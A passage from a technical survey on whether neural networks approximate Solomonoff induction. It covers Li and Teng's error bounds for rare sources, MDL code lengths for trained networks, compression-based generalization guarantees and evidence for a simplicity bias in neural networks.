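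The networks also got worse on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Transformers deteriorated soon after symbol 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. LSTMs deteriorated least. The most likely cause is the transformers' position encodings, which mark each symbol's place in the sequence, because the later positions never occurred in training. CTW does not have this problem, so matching it on 256 symbols did not mean that the transformer had learned an algorithm that works at any length.

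### Choosing which programs to learn from

Later researchers have tested whether this kind of training helps with natural data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) produced training data by passing random characters repeatedly through neural networks with random weights. Transformers trained on this data predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger transformers did better. They beat the best Markov model of up to fifth order on only some of the datasets. Further training on real data was also faster for these transformers than for ones that started with random weights.

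In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let a second network, the generator, write the programs in a language like Brainf\*ck, and train a learner on their output. They reward the generator for sequences that would push the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. The aim is to find patterns that the learner has not mastered but can build on. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would not work, since a program can always add random bytes.

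The learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as computing power increased, even though it was not trained on any natural data. Its loss followed a power law, with exponents comparable to those from training directly on natural data. The researchers did use natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. A learner trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly. Both approaches can draw on every program, so the difference comes from how often each program appears. The universality theorem ignores constant factors, so it does not account for this difference, which is large in practice.

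### The case for ordinary training data

Most language models learn from human writing and code, not from random programs. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review mainly of their own earlier work, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that such training also leads towards universal prediction, because human data come from a huge variety of processes, many of them algorithmic. On this view, the training data define an approximately universal prior with a heavy but useful bias towards human concerns.

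Their evidence includes the match with CTW, Chinchilla's compression of images and sound, and a result in chess. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to imitate the position values of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Without searching ahead, it reached a tournament rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. Training can therefore teach a network to do much of a compute-intensive calculation in a single pass, though in this case not all of it.

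The review acknowledges that a transformer with a fixed context window is not universal, that human data don't cover the output of every program, and that the gap to Solomonoff induction is "still large today". Its analysis of that gap needs a correction. Genewein and colleagues write a network's expected loss on a source $\mu$ as the sum of the entropy of the source, the extra loss of $M$, and the network's divergence from $M$. That divergence is an average over sequences drawn from $M$, whereas the loss on $\mu$ depends on sequences drawn from $\mu$. The equation holds on average over sources drawn from the prior, but it can be badly wrong for a single source.

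### Small average errors and rare sources

In October 2026, Li and Teng worked out how large this difference can be. Let $\xi$ be the exact mixture and $\rho$ a network whose divergence from it is at most $\eta$ bits, in total over the whole sequence. Let $S(\mu,\rho)$ be the total expected squared error of the network's probabilities on source $\mu$, the quantity that Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits for the ideal predictor. Averaged over sources drawn from the prior $w$, the network does almost as well as the mixture:

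$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\big[S(\mu,\rho)-S(\mu,\xi)\big]\le\eta\ln2.$$

For one particular source with prior weight $w_\mu$, the guarantee is much weaker:

$$S(\mu,\rho)\le1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The universal prior gives a source of complexity $K$ a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the second term is of order $\eta2^K$. If $\eta=0.01$, which is about as close as the best networks came to the exact predictor on 256 tosses of a coin with changing bias, the average excess error is at most 0.007. But for a source with $K=30$, the total error can reach about ten million, up to a constant factor, while the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 21.

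Li and Teng prove that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, using sequences with a rare beginning. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives some beginning $y$ of that sequence a small probability $q$. Now build a predictor as follows:

1. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except after $y$.
2. For the next $N$ symbols of the source's sequence after $y$, give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.

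Under the mixture, these altered predictions occur with probability at most $q$, and each adds at most one bit of divergence, so the total divergence is at most $qN$, which equals $\eta$ when $N=\eta/q$. But the source always prints $y$, so the predictor makes all $N$ altered predictions on its sequence, each with a squared error of one half.

The beginning must be about as improbable as the source to give the full factor of $2^K$. Li and Teng choose a beginning that no short program can print, then follow it with zeros forever. With $q=2^{-30}$ and $\eta=0.01$, the predictor keeps treating the sequence as coin flips through more than ten million zeros.

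A real network is unlikely to do exactly this, since it would have learned elsewhere that long runs of zeros continue. The theorem shows only that a low training loss can't rule out such failures. The failures also don't require very long sequences. With the same $\eta$, a predictor could treat 4,096 symbols as coin flips after any beginning whose probability is below about $2^{-19}$. In BrainPhoque, a program of only seven instructions has about that probability.

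Pseudorandom sequences are a more realistic example. The generator described earlier has 1,000 bits of code, so only about one training sequence in $2^{1000}$ would come from it. A network that treats the generator's output as coin flips loses nearly a million bits more than the ideal on each such sequence, but this adds only about $10^6\times2^{-1000}$ bits to $\eta$. A network could therefore be extremely close to the universal prior on average without breaking any cryptography.

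In a footnote to the final version of their paper, Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the errors of an approximation add to Solomonoff's bound. This is right if the errors are small on the source being predicted. But training minimizes the average error over the mixture, where a rare source has little weight, so the errors on that source can still be large.

### Testing on a different prior

Real tests fall between the average over the training prior and a single worst source. Suppose the test sources come from another prior, $w'$, which gives no source more than $C$ times its training weight. Li and Teng prove that the network's average error exceeds that of the exact mixture for the test prior by at most

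$$\ln2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\Big)^2.$$

If a family of tasks makes up 0.1 per cent of the training prior and all of the test, $C$ is 1,000. With $\eta=0.01$, the bound is about 28. Raising the family's share of training to 10 per cent reduces the bound to about 3, provided the retrained network is equally close to its new mixture. This is a reason to add examples of rare but important tasks, including artificial ones.

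The same theorem applies to a change of reference machine. If complexities on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, the weights of a source under their priors differ by a factor of at most $4^c$. One factor of $2^c$ comes from the complexities, and the other from rescaling each set of weights to add up to one. An exact mixture for the wrong machine has an excess error of order $c$. The bound for an approximate mixture is of order $c+4^c\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, the second term is about 10,000 for $c=10$ and about $10^{58}$ for $c=100$.

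These are upper bounds, and a network may do much better. But the choice of machine is usually considered harmless because it adds only a constant number of bits, and that argument does not carry over to trained networks, where the constant appears in an exponent. The same caution applies to biased sampling, which amounts to a change of machine.

Li and Teng also consider changing what the network is trained to minimise. If the training sequences are labelled by type of task, the network can minimise the excess loss on the worst type instead of the average. Each type then has its own guarantee, however rare it is. Without labels, the network can minimise the average square of a sequence's total log loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. The term $\eta/w_\mu$ is then replaced by its square root, so ten million would shrink to about 3,300. However, $\eta$ now measures the excess in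 the squared loss, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

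## How many bits does a neural network need to describe its data?

Log loss alone does not show how well a network compresses its data, because a decoder also needs the network. In Solomonoff induction, the corresponding quantity is the length of the program. It is much less clear what to count for a network with millions of weights, and different methods give answers that differ by a factor of thousands.

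### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. From a set of hypotheses, it selects the $H$ that minimizes

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and $L(D\mid H)$ is its log loss on the data $D$.

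Suppose 700 of 1,000 coin tosses come up heads. The hypothesis that the coin is fair takes almost no bits to describe, but the tosses then take 1,000 bits to encode. A bias of 0.70 takes about 7 bits to specify to the nearest hundredth, and the tosses then take 881 bits, for a total of about 888. A hypothesis that lists every toss takes 1,000 bits and leaves nothing to encode. MDL therefore selects the bias of 0.70.

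Hurwitz and colleagues point out that if each hypothesis $H$ has a prior probability of $2^{-L(H)}$, MDL chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Averaging all the hypotheses with these prior weights, as Solomonoff induction does with programs, never takes more bits than MDL, but MDL has to find and describe only one hypothesis.

### Sending the weights

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured description lengths for image classifiers. In their setting, Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, so sending the labels without a model takes $60{,}000\times\log_2 10$, or about 199,000 bits. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, it takes about 166,000 bits.

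In a two-part code, Alice trains a network, sends Bob its weights, and then sends the labels encoded using the network's predictions. At 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels take. Pruning and rounding the weights helps, but not nearly enough. A more drastic method restricts training to a random subspace with few dimensions, so Alice sends only the network's position in that subspace. On MNIST, 290 numbers are enough for 90 per cent accuracy.

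A two-part code wastes bits if it specifies the weights more precisely than the predictions require. The variational code, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed in 1993, avoids this by using a whole distribution $\beta$ of acceptable weights. With a prior $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob share, its length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(D)\big].$$

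The first term is the relative entropy between $\beta$ and the prior, and the second is the average log loss of networks drawn from $\beta$. Alice draws one set of weights from $\beta$, using bits from another message she wants to send as her source of randomness. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out $\beta$ and recover those bits, so they don't count towards the description length. If $\beta$ lets a weight vary as widely as the prior does, that weight takes no bits to describe. If both distributions are normal with the same center, but $\beta$ has an eighth of the prior's standard deviation, the weight takes about 2.3 bits.

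The variational code is at least as long as the code of the exact Bayesian mixture with the same prior. The difference is the relative entropy between $\beta$ and the true posterior. This difference may be large for a neural network, because $\beta$ usually treats the weights as independent.

### Letting the receiver train the network

With the prequential code, Alice sends the labels without sending the weights. She and Bob start with identical untrained networks, the same training program and the same random seed. Alice encodes the first few labels without a trained model. Bob decodes them, and both train their networks on those labels. Their networks are still identical, so Alice can use the new predictions to encode the next labels, and Bob can decode them. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels, and training on them gives him the final network too.

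The code's length is the sum of the network's log losses on the labels, each measured before the network trains on that label. The table gives this sum for two hypothetical networks that sort images into ten classes and retrain after 100 and 1,000 labels.

| Labels | Fast learner, bits per label | Total | Slow learner, bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3.32 | 332 | 3.32 | 332 |
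| 101–1,000 | 1.0 | 900 | 2.5 | 2,250 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 0.3 | 2,700 | 1.0 | 9,000 |
| All | | 3,932 | | 11,582 |

Suppose that after training on all 10,000 labels, both networks lose 0.2 bits per label on new images. They now predict equally well, but the slow learner's code is nearly three times as long because that network made poor predictions for longer. If Bob already had either final network, he would need about 2,000 bits for 10,000 similar labels. The remaining bits, 1,932 for the fast learner and 9,582 for the slow one, come from the worse predictions each network made while learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this excess as the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of the loss. The calculation doesn't include the number of weights, so a larger network has the shorter code if it learns from fewer examples.

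Blier and Ollivier obtained the following results on real images. Figures marked "over" count only the weights, so the true totals would be higher.

| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned or rounded weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
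| Random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational codes were long even though the networks were trained to minimize that length directly. Blier and Ollivier could not tell whether the optimization was poor, the distributions $\beta$ were too simple, or the exact Bayesian code would also have been long.

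Large networks can predict poorly at the start of a prequential code because they overfit the first few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions beat uniform guessing after about 1,000 labels, but its total code length did not fall below that of the uniform code until about 5,000 labels. Switching between models as the data arrive reduces this early loss.

Later training methods shortened the codes further. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, trained networks continuously, mixing each batch of new examples with earlier ones. This cut the code for CIFAR-10 to about 32,000 bits and for MNIST to about 3,000. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the code fell from 4.8 million bits in earlier work to 2.8 million.

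Bornschein and colleagues also used the code to choose between models. They combined a red, a green and a blue digit in each image and used the red digit as the label. After 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three colors did about equally well on held-out images. But the code for the network that saw only red was about 430 bits shorter than the others. Most of the difference came from the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

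### In-context learning as a prequential code

A language model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, so its total loss on a sequence is a prequential code length. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) applies this to in-context learning. If the sequence is a list of examples, the trained network acts as a learning algorithm, and the activations it computes from the examples take the place of the weights learned in ordinary training. Meta-training on many such lists minimizes the average prequential code length, so it favors learning algorithms that need few examples to predict well.

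To test whether this matters, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same transformer in two ways. One version predicted the answer to a new example. The other compressed its input into a short summary and then predicted an answer already in that input, so it minimized only training error. With few examples, this second version generalized worse, and it fitted needlessly complicated curves to noisy data from simple ones. With many examples, the difference disappeared, as one would expect if simplicity matters most when data are scarce.

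The in-context learner also beat a network trained from scratch by gradient descent when there were few examples. With many examples, gradient descent did better on Mastermind, a game of deducing a hidden code from scored guesses. A transformer makes one pass over its input, while gradient descent can go over the same examples as many times as needed.

Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training jointly minimizes training error and the complexity of the model that the network infers from its input. The first half of this holds in the sense that a short total code requires low loss. But "complexity" here means the extra loss while learning, which depends on the learner, and a network that has met a complicated rule often in training may pick it up from one example. Their own bound allows for this by including the learner $T$:

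$$K(D)\le L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)+K(T),$$

up to a constant. For Blier and Ollivier's networks, $T$ is a training program. If it takes 2 kilobytes, that is 16,000 bits, about four times the length of their MNIST code. For a pretrained language model, describing $T$ means sending either the weights or everything needed to repeat the pretraining, which is why Chinchilla's compression of a single gigabyte looked so poor once its weights counted.

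Good average performance on the training tasks also guarantees little about performance on a new one. For example, GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model in 2023 but is far behind current models, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that used only the frequencies of the answers.

### Codes for large models

For a large model, most of the prequential code's length goes to describing the data rather than the model, since even a perfect predictor needs many bits to encode text it has not seen. To estimate the information in the model alone, researchers commonly subtract the final network's loss on the same data from the length of the code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this estimate is not rigorous. Both quantities are upper bounds on complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference between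 the complexities. The argument for subtracting them also relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity that fails when programs have a time limit.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's loss on new test data instead. They want to know how much a language model learns in fine-tuning, and whether fine-tuning teaches an ability or brings out one that was already there. The two methods give very different results for memorized data. If a network memorizes 10,000 random ten-way labels, subtracting its training loss, which is nearly zero, leaves about 33,000 bits, while subtracting its test loss leaves about zero, because nothing it learned helps with new examples.

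Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a trained model without describing its training data. Bob's network, the student, generates its own practice text, and Alice uses a second network, the teacher, to select which text it should train on. Each step works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob use the same random seed to define a numbered list of candidate batches from the student.
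2. Alice picks a candidate so that, overall, the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution.
3. She sends its number.
4. Bob regenerates that candidate, and both train their copies of the student on it.

The number takes roughly as many bits as the relative entropy between teacher and student. If the relative entropy is 10 bits, Alice needs about a thousand candidates and sends at most about 22 bits on average, including overhead. Sending a particular batch of real text might take millions of bits. Bob never needs the teacher, which Alice usually trains on real data.

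Alice's search soon becomes impossible, because a relative entropy of 1,000 bits would require about $2^{1000}$ candidates. Splitting the batch into smaller blocks makes the search faster but the code longer. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the code's length without producing the code, by training the student directly on samples from the teacher. For language models whose size and training data are balanced to make the best use of computing power, they report codes of about one bit per weight, compared with about four for good rounding methods. At the same loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones, despite having more weights.

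### A universal code for transformers

All the codes so far depend on the researchers' choices, such as the prior over weights. A prior may have no short code for some regularity in the weights, and then MDL will not favor networks with that regularity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (ICLR 2026), Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a code for transformers can avoid this problem the way Kolmogorov complexity does.

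Their benchmark for encoding labels $Y$ given inputs $X$ is

$$C(Y\mid X)=\min_f\big\{K(f)-\log_2 p(Y\mid X;f)\big\},$$

where $f$ ranges over all computable functions that assign scores to the possible labels, and $p$ gives the resulting probabilities. A two-part code is universal if its shortest description never exceeds this benchmark by more than a constant that is the same for every dataset. By the invariance theorem, it is then at most a constant worse than any other two-part code.

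No single transformer can achieve this, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of transformers with growing resources. Let $C_R$ be the benchmark restricted to programs that use at most $R_t$ steps and $R_s$ tape cells. A description-length objective for the family is *asymptotically optimal* if its minimum is at most $C_R$ plus a constant that depends on neither the data nor these limits. As the limits rise, $C_R$ falls towards the full benchmark.

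The proof that such an objective exists builds a transformer that imitates a universal Turing machine:

1. Fix the attention and other internal weights so that the layers act as an interpreter, with the number of layers proportional to $R_t$.
2. Put the program in a prefix of up to $R_s$ adjustable tokens before the input.
3. Give the transformer that holds program $z$ a prior weight of $2^{-|z|}$, where $|z|$ is the program's length, and give all other settings of the weights zero.

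The transformer with program $z$ then takes exactly $|z|$ bits to describe, so the best two-part code matches the benchmark up to a constant. This proves that an optimal objective exists, but the prior in the proof is useless for training because it excludes every transformer that does not imitate this one Turing machine, and gradient descent cannot move between isolated programs.

Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a second objective that gradient descent can at least try to minimize. This objective is a variational code whose prior is a mixture of Gaussians, a set of bell curves centered on different values. Groups of weights share a mixture, which training adjusts. A weight near one of the centers takes few bits to describe, so the objective favors networks that reuse a small number of values.

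This version is also asymptotically optimal. If the prior for the program tokens has two narrow peaks of equal size, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1, each program bit adds one bit to the description. Tokens after the end of the program don't affect the output, so their distribution can equal the prior, which adds nothing. All layers use the same weights, so the description doesn't grow with the number of layers. The total length is again $|z|$ plus a constant.

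Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Ordinary transformers can learn parity for the lengths in their training data but usually fail on longer strings. The researchers used a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights to produce a compact solution to compare with the trained ones.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
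|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The right solution scores better on the objective by a factor of more than 3,000, but training from random weights does not find it. Training also missed the good solution for a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. The mixture collapsed into a single broad peak during training, whereas the good solution had several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for optimizers that prevent this collapse, or for other optimal codes.

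If one-way functions exist, no fast method can always find the shortest time-limited description. That does not explain the failure on parity, which has a short, easily written program that better optimizers might well find. The experiment also covers only two toy tasks, so it does not show how much shorter a description of a large language model could be.

### What a short code proves

A short description of a model can guarantee that it will work on new data. Fix a code for models before seeing the data, and then draw $m$ independent examples. With probability at least 95 per cent, every model with a description of $L$ bits has a true error rate that exceeds its training error by at most

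$$\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln20}{2m}}.$$

This is because there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of the models they describe fits the sample by luck. With 60,000 examples, the limit is about 8 percentage points for a 1,000-bit model and 24 for a 10,000-bit model. Above about 173,000 bits the formula guarantees nothing, so a description that uses 32 bits for each of a million weights is far too long.

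The prequential code does not give a suitable $L$, because Bob needs the training images to rebuild the network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by proving that, under certain conditions, the prequential code length minus the final training loss is on average at least the description length of the trained weights, given the training images. They then derive a limit on the number of test errors. But their proof adds the number of bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set and which were in the test set. Anyone with that information can describe a labelling that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The limit therefore allows every test label to be wrong, however short the prequential code is.

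In their experiments on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the same quantity had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, though, because a prequential code measures the network's loss on labels it has not yet trained on.

Requential coding avoids the difficulty because Bob can rebuild the student without any real data. Qiu and colleagues use its code length to obtain guarantees for language models with billions of weights. These guarantees are stronger than those from rounding the weights to four bits, even assuming the rounding causes no errors, and they improve as the models and their training data grow together.

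Such guarantees apply only to new data from the same source. In the parity experiment, both randomly initialized networks performed perfectly on the training data but little better than chance on longer strings. The 870-bit network did generalize to longer strings, but theorems about sampling from the training distribution could not have guaranteed this.

A code length gives only an upper bound on $K$, so it does not show how simple the data are. The same CIFAR-10 labels took 89 kilobits with the variational code, 45 with the first prequential code and 32 with better training. A long code may mean that the data are complicated or only that the learner is slow, and no general procedure can determine how much shorter the best code would be.

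## Do neural networks favour short programs?

In the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, training failed to find a short description even though the objective rewarded short ones. Yet ordinary networks usually do well on new data, even though they are trained only to lower their loss and many have enough weights to memorize the training set. One explanation is that the architecture acts as a simplicity prior. On this view, most settings of the weights compute simple functions, so training is likely to end at a simple function.

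The argument concerns the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. One example is a single neuron with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$ and 0 otherwise, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero. There are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. The two constant ones, always 0 and always 1, each come up 27.7 per cent of the time. Twelve others each come up between 1.5 and 4.8 per cent of the time. The last two, which test whether the inputs are equal or different, never come up.

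### Random weights and Boolean functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled random weights for a larger network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. A function from seven bits to one gives an output bit for each of 128 inputs, so it can be written as a 128-bit string, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) such functions. They estimated each string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. Every function that appeared frequently had low complexity.

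The bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the distribution of the weights, so this experiment could not show that the bias is what makes networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, therefore used networks with ten layers and a different type of neuron, tanh. Their bias weakens as $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights, increases. In 100 million samples with $\sigma_w=1$, which behaves much like a ReLU network, the probability of a function $f$ roughly followed

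$$P(f)\propto2^{-\tilde K(f)},$$

where $\tilde K$ is the Lempel-Ziv complexity.

This has the same form as the weight of a program in Solomonoff induction. The exponent matters because the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it were proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$ instead, functions of complexity 100 would together be about 4,000 times as probable as those of complexity 40. Mingard and colleagues found this kind of imbalance at $\sigma_w=8$. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that random weights nearly always gave one.

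They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made training errors, and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set, and picking one at random does no better than guessing. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones. With 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples from each network, the strongly biased one gave no solutions with complexity above about 70, and the weakly biased one gave none below that.

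Increasing $\sigma_w$ also made networks generalize worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These comparisons are better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters deliberately changed the bias, though a larger spread of weights may also affect gradient descent. They also show that the bias depends on the network. The 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* proves that the bias disappears in the limit of large $\sigma_w$, where every function becomes equally likely.

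However, Lempel-Ziv complexity is a poor substitute for Kolmogorov complexity because it detects repeated patterns but misses most other regularities, such as the rule behind the digits of π. For strings of only 128 bits, even Kolmogorov complexity depends heavily on the reference machine. The experiments therefore show a bias towards functions with repetitive tables of answers. Sterkenburg points out that any such bias corresponds to some computable description length.

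Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, estimated the complexity of network weights using the outputs of small Turing machines. They trained 200 networks of each of five sizes on shrunken MNIST digits, reduced the weights to zeros and ones, and looked up the estimated complexity of each 4×4 block. This estimate followed the training loss more closely than an entropy measure did. But it describes the weights rather than the function they compute, and any quantity that falls steadily during training will correlate with the loss.

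### Simple sequences

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for the same bias in language models. They generated number sequences from short expressions built out of the number 2, the position $i$, addition, multiplication and integer division, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity increased. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned more probability to simple sequences than a much smaller version did.

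GPT-3 might have learned to favour simple sequences from its training data, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. Each network generated ten binary symbols, and they measured the sequence's complexity by the length of its repeating pattern, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Simple sequences again came up exponentially more often, and training strengthened the effect. But they counted only repetition as simplicity. An untrained network that receives nearly the same input at each step will tend to repeat its output, so the result is weak evidence of a general preference for short programs.

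Goldblum and colleagues argue more broadly that real data share this bias. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning binary labels to a dataset, every learner gets half of the unseen labels right, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. But nearly all of those labelings are incompressible, and real ones usually aren't. Goldblum's team also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, laid them out as images, and used them to train networks designed for images. The networks still generalized well, although the tables lacked the spatial structure of images.

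### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning over a network's weights. The share of the weight space whose expected loss is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible falls roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that nearly optimal weights are relatively plentiful.

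In a regular model, where each parameter has its own effect on the predictions, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, because different weights can give the same predictions, and Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that $\lambda$ is then smaller. For example, suppose a model gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12+ab$ and the coin is fair. The model is right whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero, so $\lambda$ is only $\tfrac12$, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

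A Bayesian mixture over the weights uses about $\lambda\log_2n$ more bits to encode $n$ data items than the best weights do. For the KT estimator, $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which gives the extra $\tfrac12\log_2n$ bits. With a million items, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda=500$ and needs about 10,000 extra bits. A singular model with $\lambda=50$ needs about 1,000.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved in September that the same expression limits the loss of the universal prior. If the data are $n$ independent items from one source, this prior loses at most

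$$\lambda\log_2n-(m-1)\log_2\log_2n+C$$

bits more than the best weights do. Here $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $C$ stays bounded with high probability as $n$ grows.

The proof constructs a single program that picks random weights and then generates data from them. Picking the weights exactly would take infinitely many coin flips, so the program starts with a coarse region of weight space and narrows it as it goes. By the time it prints item $t$, the region is so small that moving between points within it changes the natural logarithm of the item's probability by at most $1/t^2$. These changes add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, so the probability the program gives any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian mixture's, however long the data are. By dominance, the bound extends to $M$.

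The bound works in one direction only, and the universal prior may do much better. If a coin lands heads exactly 70 per cent of the time, a model that has to learn the bias loses about $\tfrac12\log_2n$ bits after $n$ flips, while a program with 0.7 built in takes a fixed number of bits to specify, however large $n$ is. So a small learning coefficient does not show that a network has found a short program, and a source with a short program may have a large learning coefficient in a particular network. The theorem also applies to any computable Bayesian model that meets its conditions, not just to neural networks.

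### A Solomonoff induction with limits

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, removes the assumption that the data are independent. Start with a uniform prior over a region of weight space and choose any weights $w$ in it. Let $v$ be the share of the region whose predictions match those of $w$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. On $n$ items, Bayesian learning then loses at most

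$$\log_2\frac1v+n\varepsilon$$

bits more than $w$ does. This is the usual regret bound, with a volume of weights in place of a prior weight. If $v=2^{-1000}$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the regret on 100,000 items is at most 1,100 bits.

Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of limited length, running time and memory has a similar bound, with the program's length in place of $\log_2(1/v)$. Bushnaq proposes that Bayesian learning on a network is nearly equivalent to this restricted version. An earlier sketch presented the equivalence as probably provable, but the finished post leaves it as two conjectures.

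The easier conjecture, that a mixture over programs predicts nearly as well as any network, is probably true because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any chosen precision. The converse is that Bayesian learning on a network predicts nearly as well as any program within the time and memory limits. This probably fails for many architectures. For example, a family of polynomials counts as a network under Bushnaq's definition, but polynomials cannot run arbitrary programs.

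For transformers that write out their reasoning, the converse is still open. The difficulty is that weights the program doesn't use must not disturb the computation, whatever values they have. Bushnaq's attempts at a proof keep multiplying the program's length by some factor. If that factor were 10, learning a 1,000-bit program could take 10,000 bits, so a network's prior would fall off much faster with length than the universal prior.

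### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Both bounds assume Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts one setting of the weights step by step. A reader of *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* objected that these are completely different learning algorithms. However, Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, covering many datasets and architectures, in which the two agreed "to first order". In their Boolean experiments, multiplying the prior by the likelihood predicted well how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be.

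Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found much larger differences on images. They used networks with about 76,000 or more weights, each either 1 or −1, and estimated how accurate a typical network is on new images if it fits every training example. Sampling weights until some happened to fit would have taken far too long. Instead, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is steered to visit rare levels of accuracy as often as common ones. Some runs took more than 600 hours. The table shows the results for their basic network:

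| Data | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
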